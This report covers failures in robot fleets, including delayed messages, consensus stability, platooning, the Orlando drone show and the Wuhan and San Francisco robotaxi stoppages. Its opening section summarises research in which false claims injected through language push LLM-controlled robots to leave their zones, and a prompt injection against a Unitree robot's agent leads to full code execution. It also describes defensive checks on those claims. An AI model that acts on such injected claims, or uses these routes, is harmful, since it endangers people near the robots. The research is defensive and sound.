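*When Coordination Becomes a Threat* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, August 2026) compared three ways of organising a team of robots. In the first, the robots plan by talking directly to each other. In the second, a central language model proposes a plan and the robots work out the details among themselves. In the third, the central model makes the decisions throughout, and the robots only send it feedback. The study used GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4o and Qwen3-235B, a 2025 model. Unitree's technical staff had told the researchers that the Go2-Air robots on sale in China used Qwen3.

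The clearest comparison comes from a patrol by six ground robots and three drones, which the team ran with the second and third arrangements. An outsider could talk to one robot and tried to get all nine to leave their zones. The average number of unsafe actions, out of nine possible ones, was:

| Arrangement | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-4o | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central proposal, then robots talk | 8.8 | 6.2 | 8.8 |
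| Central model decides throughout | 1.4 | 1.8 | 0.6 |

When the central model stayed in charge, it had to accept a false claim before the claim could affect the other robots. Central control helped less consistently when the attacker already controlled one of the robots. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, the average fell only from 6.0 to 4.6 out of eight, and with GPT-4o it rose from zero to 0.6.

The study tested the first arrangement on different tasks from the others, so its results are harder to compare. In that arrangement, an outsider's claim entered the robots' own communication in 92.9% of attempts, compared with 30.4% when the central model decided throughout. The tasks may explain some of this difference. In one of the centralized team's tasks, robots had to provide evidence from an inspection before they could hand over items.

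These results favour central planning, but the study assumed that the attacker could not compromise the central model directly. The operator would have to protect that model much better than it protects any single robot.

Written safety rules were not a reliable substitute for a safer arrangement. The team ran each test with and without the rules. In a warehouse patrol by six robots that talked directly to each other, the rules reduced the average number of unsafe actions from 6.0 to 1.6 with GPT-4o. The average stayed at 5.6 with Qwen3 and was slightly higher with the rules for GPT-3.5-Turbo. Across all tasks, however, the rules raised the average security score against direct attacks from 65.5 to 91.4.

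### Checking the claim instead of the sender

Huang and colleagues therefore added a check between the robots called the Claim Provenance and Verification Gate ("provenance" means where a claim came from). The gate looks for evidence about the claim in each message, such as an inspection record, and classifies the claim as verified, contradicted, in need of a local check, or unverified. Verified messages pass unchanged. The gate adds a warning to all other messages that the claim does not prove, for example, that an area is clear or that somebody has approved a handover.

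The team tested the gate with Qwen3, using one task for each arrangement. The share of cases with a violation changed as follows:

| Arrangement | Attack by an outsider | Attack by a compromised robot |
|---|---|---|
| Robots talk directly | 93.3% → 44.4% | 100% → 55.6% |
| Central proposal, then robots talk | 87.5% → 37.5% | 66.7% → 54.2% |
| Central model decides throughout | 33.3% → 11.1% | 38.9% → 16.7% |

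On average, violations fell from 70.0% to 36.6%. That is a large improvement for a method that only adds a sentence to a message, but more than a third of the attacks still had some success. The exact figures are uncertain because the team ran each setting only three times and did not test the gate with other models.

The gate probably fails so often because its warning is just more text, and the language model can give it too little weight. In three of the six settings, robots repeated the false claim more often with the gate than without it, although they acted on it less often. Ordinary software could enforce a stricter rule, such as stopping a robot at the edge of its zone until the operator's server confirmed the new boundary, whatever the language model had planned. The robot would lose time waiting for genuine changes to be confirmed, and would have to stay where it was if it lost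 its connection.

The evidence must also come from a source other than the robot making the claim, because a compromised robot can invent an inspection record as easily as a status report. In a warehouse, a second robot could check the claim with its own sensors, as in the experiments where robots drove to a reported landmark before voting on it. For claims that no sensor can check, such as whether a manager has approved a handover, the robots need a record that they can read but not write to.

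*Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* proposes a more general version of this idea, in which information reaches the planner with its source, its age and a list of the actions it may influence. A teammate's message might then be allowed to change a robot's route but not its safety rules, even if the message looked harmless. The survey also describes a form of isolation in which each robot's language model keeps its own record of instructions and conversations, so that a malicious instruction to one does not directly enter the others. The false reports in the experiments by Huang and colleagues would still get through, because they travel in the messages that robots need to exchange.

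Claim checks and protection against malicious code depend on each other. An attacker with full control of a robot could switch off the claim checks running on it, so receiving robots have to run their own. An attack through language can also lead to control of the whole machine. Qu and colleagues used a malicious instruction to manipulate the AI agent on a Unitree robot, then ran their own code with full control. If that code exploited a wormable flaw, it could spread to other robots over Bluetooth, even those without a language model. Limiting the agent to a short list of permitted actions, with no access to the operating system, would block this route while still letting it tell the robot where to walk.

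## What happens when messages arrive late or not at all?

Late messages can cause collisions in a fleet even when there is no attacker and no faulty sensor. Robots that coordinate their motion are then responding to their neighbours' past positions, and correcting for outdated differences in position can make them overshoot. They can allow for the age of the data and keep their own means of avoiding collisions, but both measures require them to move more slowly or stay farther apart.

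### Where the other robot was

Suppose two robots drive towards each other at 2 metres per second each, and a server regularly sends both the distance between them. If that distance is 300 milliseconds old, the robots are 1.2 metres closer together than reported. Each needs 1 metre to stop if it brakes at 2 m/s², so they have to start braking when the reported distance is 3.2 metres, although 2 metres would be enough with fresh data.

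If each message includes a timestamp and the sender's velocity, the receiver can remove much of this error by estimating how far the sender has moved since. The remaining error comes from changes in the sender's speed after it transmitted. A neighbour that brakes or accelerates at 2 m/s² is 9 centimetres from its predicted position after 0.3 seconds and 1 metre away after one second. The robots' clocks also have to agree, because a difference of 0.1 seconds misplaces a robot moving at 2 metres per second by 20 centimetres.

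In *Learning Multi-Agent Local Collision-Avoidance for Collaborative Carrying tasks with Coupled Quadrupedal Robots* (2026), an external computer directs two four-legged robots by radio. Each robot's map of the nearby terrain takes 25 milliseconds on average to reach the computer. The computer makes 20 decisions per second, which adds 50 milliseconds, and the reply takes another 25. The researchers wanted the robots to stay 10 centimetres from the nearest obstacle, so they limited the speed to 1 metre per second, at which the robots travel 10 centimetres during the total delay of 100 milliseconds. They then lowered the limit to 0.8 metres per second because the radio was sometimes slower. The lower limit covers delays of up to 125 milliseconds, but it leaves no distance for braking.

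### Why messages are late or lost

Robots on the same radio channel have to take turns. A 300-byte message takes 0.4 milliseconds to send at 6 megabits per second, a common rate for direct vehicle radio. At ten messages per second each, 250 vehicles would fill the channel, and in practice fewer are enough to congest it because there are pauses between messages. Vehicles can respond by sending less often, but at two messages per second, a vehicle's last reported position may be half a second old. Two robots that can't receive each other's signals may also transmit at the same time, so that a third robot between them receives neither message.

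Other devices on the same frequencies cause interference, and steel shelves block or reflect signals. If a robot lost one message in five at random, the chance of losing any given five in a row would be only about 1 in 3,000. But a robot behind a steel rack may lose every message until it comes out. An operator therefore needs to know the longest gap between messages as well as the average loss rate.

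Jamming is deliberate interference that drowns out messages. Signatures and encryption do not help, because the message never arrives in readable form. In open space, received power falls with the square of the distance, so a robot receives four times as much power from a jammer 50 metres away as from an equally powerful access point 100 metres away. Changing frequencies and using directional antennas make jamming harder but not impossible. Satellite positioning receivers are even easier to jam, but a jammed robot detects that it has no position, while a robot receiving spoofed signals might not detect that its position is false.

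In the war in Ukraine, jamming was so common by 2025 that both armies flew many small drones on fibre-optic cables instead of radio. A jammer cannot block the signal in the cable, which unwinds behind the drone, but the cable adds weight and can snag. Most of these drones have their own human pilot and do not work as a fleet. A fleet could hardly use cables, because robots that cross each other's paths would tangle them.

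A fleet can also split into groups that communicate internally but not with each other. Suppose a robot reserves a narrow aisle by asking every robot it can reach. After a split, each group may give the same aisle to a different robot. One remedy is to let a group grant reservations only if it contains more than half the fleet. If ten robots split into six and four, the six can continue and the four have to wait, but if they split evenly, all ten have to wait.

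### When delay prevents agreement

Delay can also stop robots from agreeing at all. Suppose five robots on a straight track want to meet at one point, and each continuously adjusts its speed as follows:

dx_i/dt = Σ_j [x_j(t − τ) − x_i(t − τ)]

Here x_i is the position of robot i, τ is the delay, and the sum covers the robots that robot i exchanges messages with. Robot i adds 1 metre per second to its speed towards each neighbour for every metre between them (a unit gain). If the delay is long, the robot keeps driving to close a gap that no longer exists, and overshoots.

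Olfati-Saber and Murray, in *Consensus problems in networks of agents with switching topology and time-delays* (2004), worked out how much delay is tolerable. If all links work in both directions and have the same delay, the robots agree on the average of their starting values exactly when

τ < π / (2 λ_max).

λ_max is the largest eigenvalue of the network's Laplacian, a matrix with each robot's number of neighbours on the diagonal, −1 for every linked pair and 0 for every other pair. For five robots that are all linked to each other, λ_max is 5 and the limit is 0.31 seconds. At exactly that delay, they would swing back and forth about every 1.3 seconds without ever settling. With a longer delay, the swings would grow.

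The table applies the formula to several networks with unit gains. The two networks of 20 robots are examples from *Consensus and Cooperation in Networked Multi-Agent Systems* (Olfati-Saber, Fax and Murray, 2007).

| Network | λ_max | Delay limit | Time to halve the slowest-fading difference, without delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 robots, all linked | 5 | 0.31 s | 0.14 s |
| 5 robots in a ring | 3.62 | 0.43 s | 0.50 s |
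| 5 robots, four linked only to the fifth | 5 | 0.31 s | 0.69 s |
| 20 robots in a ring, four neighbours each | 6.24 | 0.25 s | 1.4 s |
| 20 robots linked at random, up to eight neighbours | 9.37 | 0.17 s | 2.8 s |
| 50 robots, all linked | 50 | 0.03 s | 0.01 s |

More links can lower the tolerable delay because each robot adds up its differences from all its neighbours, so a robot with more neighbours reacts more strongly to equally old information. A single hub is enough to lower the tolerable delay. The five robots with one hub have only four links, but they tolerate no more delay than the five fully linked robots and take longer to agree. Olfati-Saber and colleagues therefore advise against networks in which some robots have very many neighbours.

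Since λ_max is never more than twice the largest number of neighbours, d, a delay below π/(4d) is always safe. A designer can use this limit without knowing the whole network. Halving the gains doubles the delay limit, but the robots take twice as long to agree.

A few links between distant robots speed up agreement more than many short ones. In a simulation by Olfati-Saber and colleagues, 100 robots with 300 links agreed about 22 times faster when some links were rewired at random than when all links were between nearest neighbours. With only nearest-neighbour links, the robots needed 1,000 links to reach a similar speed. But distant robots may be out of radio range, and relaying their messages adds delay.

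The limit no longer applies if each robot compares its neighbours' old values with its own current one, so that x_i(t) replaces x_i(t − τ) in the equation. *Stability of continuous-time distributed consensus algorithms* (Moreau, 2008) proved that robots then agree whatever the delay, even if some links work in only one direction. A robot can make this comparison when a neighbour sends its position by radio, but not when it measures the distance to the neighbour with a camera that takes 0.2 seconds to process an image, because both positions in that measurement are equally old.

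When messages arrive late, the robots may agree on something other than the average, because robots with many neighbours count for more in the result. With a delay of one second, the hub in the group of five robots counts for 38% of the result instead of 20%, assuming all five held their starting values for the second before they began. If the hub starts at 25 metres and the others at 20, they meet at 21.9 metres instead of 21. This difference hardly matters for a meeting point, but a fleet that combines sensor readings would get a biased estimate.

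Both results assume that a robot can change its speed instantly, which real vehicles can't. Olfati-Saber and colleagues give an example of a formation whose vehicles respond more slowly and with a time delay. The formation was stable until a single link was added, which had one vehicle also use its position relative to another. Testing each vehicle alone would not have revealed the problem, because a single vehicle had a comfortable stability margin.

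### Links that come and go

Robots can reach agreement without all being in contact at the same time. Suppose robots A, B and C need to travel at the same speed and start at 1.0, 1.0 and 1.6 metres per second. A and B can communicate only in odd rounds, B and C only in even ones, and each time a pair communicates, both robots adopt the average of their two speeds. After six rounds, all three are within 0.02 metres per second of each other, and further rounds bring them closer to 1.2, the average of their starting speeds.

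Olfati-Saber and colleagues cite a 2003 theorem by Jadbabaie, Lin and Morse that covers this case. It divides time into periods of fixed length. If the two-way links that work at some point during each period would together connect all the robots, the robots eventually agree. The value they agree on lies within the range of their starting values, but it generally depends on the order in which links appeared, so nobody can predict it. If the working links connect all the robots at every moment, robots using the averaging rule above settle on the exact average, however often the links change. They agree at least as fast as they would on the slowest of the networks that occur.

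A guarantee that robots will eventually agree does not prevent them from colliding before they do. Three robots that will agree on a speed after six rounds of messages may be too close together after two. The guarantee also fails if the network splits permanently, because each group then agrees on its own value.

Delay causes a different problem when robots plan their paths together. In a common method, consensus ADMM, each robot proposes a path and compares it with the others' proposals. Disagreements incur a penalty that grows the longer they last. Suppose robot A has already agreed to cross a junction at 12 seconds instead of 10, but robot B still has the old plan. B's software increases the penalty for a conflict that no longer exists. Tajbakhsh, Saravanos and colleagues (2025), in *Delay-Aware Distributed Multi-Robot Motion Planning*, found that these false disagreements accumulate.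 Adjusting the penalties automatically could work worse than keeping them fixed, because the adjustments also responded to the false disagreements.

In their own version, Tajbakhsh and colleagues give less weight to older proposals. They conclude that what matters is how well the software accounts for the age of its data, not how long or frequent the delays are. That is plausible for moderate delays, but no weighting can help if a proposal arrives after the robots have reached the junction.

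### Driving close together

A platoon is a line of vehicles that follow each other closely under automatic control. Radio makes short gaps possible because a vehicle can signal that it is braking before the one behind can measure it. If the front vehicle brakes at 3 m/s², after 0.2 seconds it has slowed by only 0.6 metres per second and the gap has shrunk by 6 centimetres. A follower with only radar can't react until such changes are large enough to distinguish from measurement noise.

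A platoon also has to be string stable, meaning that a disturbance does not grow as it travels down the line. If each vehicle changes speed by 1.1 times as much as the one in front (a gain of 1.1), the disturbance is about 1.1¹⁰ = 2.6 times as large after ten vehicles, so a drop of 3 metres per second at the front becomes 7.8 metres per second. After 20 vehicles, the drop would be 20 metres per second, enough to stop vehicles travelling at city speeds. With a gain of 0.9, 35% of the disturbance would be left after ten vehicles. The gain depends on the disturbance's frequency (how quickly the speed rises and falls), and a string-stable platoon needs a gain of at most 1 at every frequency.

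In a standard model of following by radar alone, string stability requires a time gap of at least twice the vehicle's lag in carrying out an acceleration command. With a lag of 0.5 seconds, the gap has to be at least one second, or 25 metres at 90 km/h. If radio allowed the vehicles to drive 10 metres apart and then failed, every follower would have to open its gap by 15 metres. The tenth follower would have to drop back 150 metres relative to the leader, which takes 30 seconds if it drives 5 metres per second slower. During this time the gaps are too short for radar alone, so hard braking at the front is especially dangerous.

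Jeroen Ploeg and colleagues tested a gentler fallback in *Graceful Degradation of Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control* (2015). When messages about the front car's acceleration stopped arriving, the following car estimated it from its own sensors. In simulations and experiments with real vehicles, this limited the growth of disturbances noticeably better than switching to radar-based cruise control. The estimate only partly made up for the lost messages, so the cars still needed longer gaps than when messages were arriving.

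The same fallback can help against a false message if the follower detects it. If the front car reports that it is accelerating at 2 m/s² while it is braking at 3 m/s², its reported and real speeds differ by 1 metre per second after 0.2 seconds, which radar can detect. A smaller discrepancy could fall within the radar's measurement error, and a follower that reacted to every small difference would often widen the short gap unnecessarily.

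### What a robot can do alone

The simplest protection is a safety margin that grows with the age of the data. A robot that follows another at speed v needs a gap of at least

gap = v × age + v²/(2 × own braking) − v²/(2 × front robot's braking).

A robot following another needs a gap long enough to avoid a collision if the front robot started to brake as hard as it can just after its last message. In this example, both robots travel at 2 metres per second, and the follower brakes at 2 m/s² and the front robot at 4 m/s². The follower then needs a gap of 1.1 metres if its data is 0.3 seconds old and 2.5 metres if the data is one second old. For robots 1 metre long, the longer gap reduces the capacity of a lane from about 57 robots per minute to 34.

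At a crossing, a robot waiting for a neighbour's message must allow for the neighbour moving in any direction. If the last message came two seconds ago and the neighbour's top speed is 2 metres per second, the neighbour could be anywhere within 4 metres of its last reported position. In a narrow aisle, that area leaves no way past, and a robot that avoided it completely might never move. The robot can instead drive on as long as it can always stop before reaching the area, and extend its plan whenever a new message arrives. It still loses time when it slows or stops for a neighbour that was nowhere near its path.

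A local collision stop works without messages. The robot's own lidar, camera or bumper triggers the brakes, ideally through separate electronics that the planning software cannot override. At 2 metres per second, with a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and braking at 2 m/s², a robot needs 1.2 metres to stop, so two robots that meet head-on must detect each other at least 2.4 metres apart. Shelf corners block their view, so they have to slow down there. The sensors also add to the cost of every robot and sometimes stop it for a harmless object, such as a strip of hanging plastic.

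A fleet can do without most of its messages if each robot can keep itself safe. *Decentralized Multi-Robot Relative Navigation in Unknown, Structurally Constrained Environments under Limited Communication* (2025) simulated robots that avoided nearby obstacles on their own and shared a simplified map of the possible routes. When only 20% of messages arrived, the robots took 12% longer to finish than when all of them did. Performance fell sharply when no messages arrived. Occasional updates were enough because routes through a building change slowly. The result doesn't apply to fleets whose robots need each other's current positions to avoid a collision.

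A robot also needs a set routine for when the link does not come back. A warehouse robot can usually stop, but a robotaxi that stops after losing its central service may block a road. A drone has to hover, land or fly back before its battery runs out. The operator has to choose how long the drone waits before starting this routine. At 5 metres per second, a drone that waits ten seconds flies another 50 metres, but one that waits only one second will often interrupt its work because of a brief loss of signal.

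A routine that is safe for one drone can be dangerous for a fleet. If a jammer cuts off 50 drones at once and they all return to the same place, they may collide on the way. Spacing their altitudes 2 metres apart would take up almost 100 metres of height. Some operators accept losing the drones instead. FLYING's *Questions Remain After July Fourth Drone Show Falls Apart* describes another company's safety plan, which includes a two-layer geofence (a boundary set in software) and a procedure for sending malfunctioning drones into a lake. This protects the audience as long as the drones still respond and nobody is on the water.

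### What went wrong in Orlando?

The drone show in Orlando in December 2024 had trouble with its wireless network, but the later findings point mainly to wrong settings. In its preliminary report, the NTSB mentioned that the file with the flight paths was unsent and that the centre of the show was not completely aligned. WDBO's *NTSB* (2026) summarises the final findings, which give the probable cause as the pilot's failure to place the show's centre over the spot where the drones stood. WDBO does not mention the unsent file, so it is unclear whether the NTSB still counts it among the causes.

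The centre entered in the software was about 5 metres off, so the software assigned drones to the wrong flight paths. Several drones crossed paths during take-off and collided. The 7-degree rotation moved the show about 18 metres closer to the spectators. According to the two reports combined, about 48 drones, roughly a tenth of the fleet, fell into the lake or were recovered by the crew or police.

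The drones also had inconsistent settings, because only 498 of the 500 received a change to the show's centre. WDBO does not report whether the other two were the ones the crew removed before take-off. If they were, this error did no harm. The geofence setting was also out of date. Sky Elements, the operator, had reduced its standard buffer from 5 metres to 1 metre twelve days earlier, but the pilot had not updated the laptop. The larger buffer put the fence closer to the audience.

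A green status light can mean that a drone is connected and ready, even if the drone has the wrong data. Software could require every drone to send back a digital fingerprint of its stored settings, and block the show unless all the fingerprints match the approved version. This check would have caught an unsent file or two drones with old positions, but not a wrong centre that the operator had approved and sent to every drone. To catch that error, the software could compare the entered centre with the parked drones' own position measurements.

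The NTSB found that Sky Elements had no formal process for a second person to check the critical settings. The company has since added such a check, more training and more setup time. The extra time matters because the connection problems before the show took up time the crew could have used to check the settings, even if those problems did not directly cause the collisions.

After the collisions, the pilot let the show continue. Pausing it would have taken several steps and left hundreds of drones in the air for the crew to bring down, so he judged it safer to let the drones finish their planned paths. The remaining drones landed without further incident.

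## Why have whole robotaxi fleets stopped at once?

Robotaxis drive themselves but sometimes depend on their operator's servers or staff. If many cars need help at the same time and get no answer, they may all stop where they are. This happened in San Francisco in December 2025, when requests from Waymo's cars overwhelmed the staff who answer them. It probably also happened in Wuhan in March 2026, when cars from the Chinese technology company Baidu appear to have lost contact with its cloud service.

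### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

Police in Wuhan began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m. that cars from Apollo Go, Baidu's robotaxi service, were blocking roads, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). The next day, the police blamed a "system failure" and said they were still investigating its cause. The usual figure of at least 100 cars comes from a traffic officer in a video, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Baidu had over 1,000 cars in the city, so the failure may have stopped only about a tenth of the fleet, though it is unclear how many cars were on the road that evening.

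The cars stopped without pulling over. Tech Brew's *The day the robotaxis froze* (2026) reports that some were in the fast lane, with traffic passing on both sides. Other vehicles hit some of the stopped cars, but the police reported no injuries. Gioino's *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* (2026) reports that some cars stopped on overpasses and elevated roads, and that passengers were stuck for up to two hours.

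*Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) includes an account from one of these passengers, Lu Guanggu. His car stopped on an elevated ring road, and a journey of about 20 minutes took nearly two hours. After half an hour, an automated message in the car gave a "network issue" as the cause. He could open the doors but stayed inside because of the traffic. The car left the main carriageway only after the in-car SOS system responded. This suggests that the car could still drive and was waiting for an instruction, but one passenger's account cannot show whether the other cars were in the same state.

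Some passengers got help much faster than others. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) quotes one who pressed the SOS button and reached an employee within seconds. The employee mentioned a network fault and let the passenger get out. Another passenger's emergency calls kept getting cut off, and it took more than 20 phone calls to reach customer service, according to 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026).

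Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, thought a broken link between the cars and Baidu's servers was more likely than a fault in the driving software. Analysts cited in TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) thought either was possible. By July, 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) stated as fact that the cars had stopped in place because they lost contact with the cloud, but named no source.

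The city's transport bureau promised on 2 April to publish its findings. In September, FintecDaily reported that Baidu had still not disclosed the cause. Lost contact is therefore the best available explanation, but it is unconfirmed and does not explain why the link failed. A passenger could not tell whether the cause was a crashed server, a faulty update or a problem in the phone network.

Similar failures had happened in 2022, when cars from Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, lost contact with the company's servers at least four times in a couple of months, according to *When Self-Driving Cars Won't Drive*. On 28 June, nearly 60 cars in San Francisco lost contact. They had no safety drivers, so they blocked traffic until they could move again or someone came for them.

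### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

A fire at a PG&E substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. But sometimes a car first asks a remote helper to confirm that it can go, and waits for the answer. The helper sends the car advice but does not steer it, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

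Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when it had few cars on the road. A wrong decision at a dark junction can cause a serious collision, whereas a check usually causes only a short wait. The checks had worked well in smaller power cuts.

In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services, Waymo (2026) gives this timeline:

- **From noon:** The cars encountered some dark signals but had no notable problems with them.
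- **About 3 p.m.:** Waymo began returning cars to the depot because some of its own buildings had lost power.
- **About 5 p.m.:** Requests for confirmation rose far above the usual number, and answers took longer.
- **About 5:55 p.m.:** Waymo suspended its service and hurried to park or recall its cars.

The city noticed problems earlier. Mary Ellen Carroll, head of its Department of Emergency Management, told a hearing on 2 March 2026 that they began almost immediately. *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout?* (Mondros and Harrison-Caldwell, 2025) reports that a resident complained about a Waymo stuck at a dark signal at about 2:30 p.m. A few early stops could still fit Waymo's timeline.

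Pressure from the city may also have led Waymo to suspend its service sooner. Mayor Daniel Lurie said he had called Waymo's chief executive and asked for the cars to leave the road immediately. Waymo does not mention the call in its accounts.

### 1,593 stops, not 1,593 cars

The county's transportation authority, SFCTA, wrote in its summary of the hearing that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but that figure counts stops, not cars. Waymo recorded 1,593 stops between noon and 11 p.m., and 829 of its cars drove in the affected area at some point during those hours. That is an average of 1.9 stops per car, though some cars may have stopped many times and others not at all.

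The Commission counts a stop if it lasts at least two minutes and the car cannot proceed without outside help. Waymo points out that its total of 1,593 stops also includes those in ordinary traffic jams. Even if all of them had been at dark signals, there would have been fewer than one stop for every four signals the cars crossed.

In over 96% of cases, the car eventually drove on by itself. In the rest, people had to retrieve the car, which matches the 63 retrievals in SFCTA's summary. But the number of stops is a poor measure of the disruption, because a car that waited two minutes counts the same as one that blocked a junction for an hour. Waymo declined to tell the hearing how long its cars had obstructed traffic. It had at first withheld even the number of stops as a trade secret, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026).

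At least three cars directly hindered the emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. The Voice of San Francisco reports that city staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and that one of them spent 53 minutes on hold. The hotline had the same weakness as the remote helpers, since one event caused many people to need it at once. Waymo's incident response manager, Sam Cooper, admitted that "we did not perform well in that regard", according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

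### Did the mobile network fail?

Many experts first suspected that the blackout had cut the cars off from their helpers. Axios reported that the blackout had knocked out mobile networks. Two days later, a Waymo spokesperson told Mondros and Harrison-Caldwell that its effect on "local connectivity" had delayed some confirmations. In its later blog post and its filing, Waymo mentioned only the large number of requests.

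Network trouble therefore played some part, but it was probably not the main cause, because Waymo's helpers were receiving too many requests and a car without a connection cannot send one. A weak connection could still have made the backlog worse. For example, a helper who has to wait for a car's camera images can answer fewer requests in an hour. Waymo has not said how much of the delay came from the network.

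The distinction matters for preventing a repeat, because more helpers would shorten a backlog but could not help a car without a signal. A second mobile network would help such a car only if that network's masts still had power.

### How a queue stops a fleet

Waymo has about 70 remote helpers in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, according to The Voice of San Francisco, but it would not say at the hearing how many cars each one handles. Such a team can fall behind quickly, as an example with invented numbers shows.

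Suppose a fleet has 1,000 cars, and its helpers can answer 600 requests an hour. The cars normally send 200 an hour, so they rarely have to wait. If a blackout raises the number of requests to 2,000 an hour, the queue grows by 1,400 requests an hour. After 15 minutes, 350 cars are waiting, and a car that asks for help then has to wait 35 minutes.

This is slightly too pessimistic, because a waiting car doesn't ask anything new. A total of 2,000 requests an hour from 1,000 moving cars is two per car. If W cars are waiting, only the other 1,000 − W can send new requests, so the queue grows as follows:

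dW/dt = 2 × (1,000 − W) − 600

W = 700 × (1 − e^(−2t)), with t in hours

After 15 minutes, 275 cars are waiting, and after an hour, 605 are. The number levels off at 700 because the 300 cars still driving send only 600 requests an hour, which is as many as the helpers can answer. By then, each request takes 70 minutes.

The operator would need more than three times as many helpers to keep up with 2,000 requests an hour. It could instead let the cars decide for themselves in three out of four cases, which would leave 500 requests an hour, few enough for the existing helpers to answer. Acting early also helps, because queues take time to clear. If requests fell back to 200 an hour when 350 cars were waiting, the helpers would need about 50 minutes to catch up.

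The order in which helpers answer the cars matters too. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith notes that photos from San Francisco show some robotaxis blocking others. If car A is stuck behind car B, telling A to go does nothing until B moves. He suggests that the software may have to free particular cars first instead of treating each one independently. He also suspects that poor handling of queues makes delays longer than a shortage of helpers alone would.

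Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, called the stoppage an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars, according to Fortune (2025). The calculation supports his emphasis on operations, but the rule that made the cars wait was also part of their design. That rule was reasonable for each car but caused a problem when hundreds of them followed it at once.

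### What the operators changed

Waymo now gets an automatic alert when requests about dark traffic signals suddenly increase. It can also mark a region as having a blackout. A Waymo manager told the hearing that cars there no longer need to ask for help at dark signals (Frances Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). The company has also given its hotline staff more training and introduced a system for handling the most urgent problems first.

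These changes address the main cause by reducing the number of questions cars ask and letting Waymo react sooner. However, the blackout notice travels by radio, so cars already on the road might not receive it if the mobile network failed along with the traffic lights. A car could partly compensate by inferring a blackout after passing several dark signals in a row. Letting cars decide more often also means that helpers will catch fewer of their mistakes.

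Much less is known about changes at Baidu. Apollo Go suspended its whole Wuhan service on 1 April, and China later stopped issuing new permits for self-driving cars. *趴窝60天后，武汉人呼唤萝卜快跑* (王, 2026) reports that when the cars returned in other cities, they had new paint and a card showing where to find the emergency door release and the escape hammer. The card may help a passenger get out, but it does not prevent the car from stopping in the fast lane.

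Since 18 August, Apollo Go's terms have also listed network failures, power cuts and hacking among the risks passengers accept when they order a ride. Some people in Wuhan's outer districts could book cars again that month. In November, however, local authorities said the cars were being tested in one district before a gradual return to commercial service, according to 虎嗅网's *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国？* (2026).

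### Why a hundred safe stops can be dangerous

If one robotaxi stops on a city street, other drivers can usually go around it, and a recovery crew can focus on that car. Two robotaxis that stop side by side can block a two-lane road, and the crew and any ambulance then have to get through the traffic jam.

Recovery also takes longer when many cars stop at once. If ten crews each need 20 minutes per car, they need 3 hours and 20 minutes to remove a hundred cars. Serious harm also becomes more likely. If each stopped car independently has a 1% chance of blocking an emergency vehicle, the chance that at least one of a hundred does so is about 63%.

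On a fast road, even the first few minutes after a car stops are dangerous. A driver at 80 km/h who takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 75 metres to stop. A bend or a lorry can hide a stationary car until the driver is closer than that. Passengers have to choose between staying in a car that another vehicle may hit and walking across lanes of moving traffic.

### Stop, pull over or drive on?

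When an automated vehicle cannot continue safely, it is meant to reach a state that engineers call a minimal risk condition. Stopping in the lane or at the roadside can count as one. Smith has argued for years that the definition needs a minimum standard. In his view, a car that waits in a live lane where a human driver would not should arguably be classed as level 3, which relies on a person to take over, rather than level 4, which does not.

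An operator can choose between three main responses when a car loses contact with its servers or gets no answer from a helper:

| Response | What the car needs | Problem when many cars do it |
|---|---|---|
| Stop in place | Working brakes | They block lanes, junctions and emergency routes |
| Pull over | Working sensors and steering, and a free space | They may compete for the same few spaces |
| Drive on | A complete onboard driving system and a stored map | They may miss new road closures or an order to return |

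Stopping in place makes sense if a car can no longer detect its surroundings or steer reliably, because further movement could cause a collision. A lost connection does not damage the sensors, so there is little reason for a car that can drive without the server to stop in a fast lane. Zhu told Wang of Jiemian News that the Wuhan cars should ideally have pulled over. A planned Chinese safety standard would require cars to handle such failures with their onboard systems.

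The type of fault also indicates whether other cars in the fleet are likely to be affected. A broken camera usually affects one car, but a lost server connection may well affect hundreds. A car that loses its connection should therefore be programmed to expect that others will need somewhere to stop too. A short loss of signal, as in a tunnel, should not trigger a stop. If the connection stays down, the car could continue to a suitable place off the main road. In two minutes at 50 km/h, it would cover almost 1.7 kilometres, which is often enough to leave an elevated road.

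Pulling over works less well if hundreds of cars do it at once. An elevated road may have no hard shoulder, and cars that stop at the nearest free kerb may block a bus stop or the entrance to a fire station. An operator could store a list of acceptable stopping places in each car, with different places assigned to different cars in advance. In San Francisco, Waymo could still communicate with its cars, so it instructed them to park and then brought them back to its depots in waves.

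Driving on keeps the roads clear, and Waymo's cars often managed it at the 7,000 dark signals. But driving on is a bad choice if the driving software may be at fault or conditions are getting worse. During the blackout, Waymo delayed cancelling trips so that passengers could reach their destinations, which also kept cars in the affected area for longer. An operator could let cars with passengers finish their trips and take empty ones off the road at once.

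Koopman told Axios that Waymo should hold mock disaster drills and invite city officials to take part. Such a drill would have to disconnect many cars at once, because a test with one car could show that it pulls over correctly, but not whether there is room for a hundred more to do the same or whether anyone answers the hotline.

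## What do laws and standards require?

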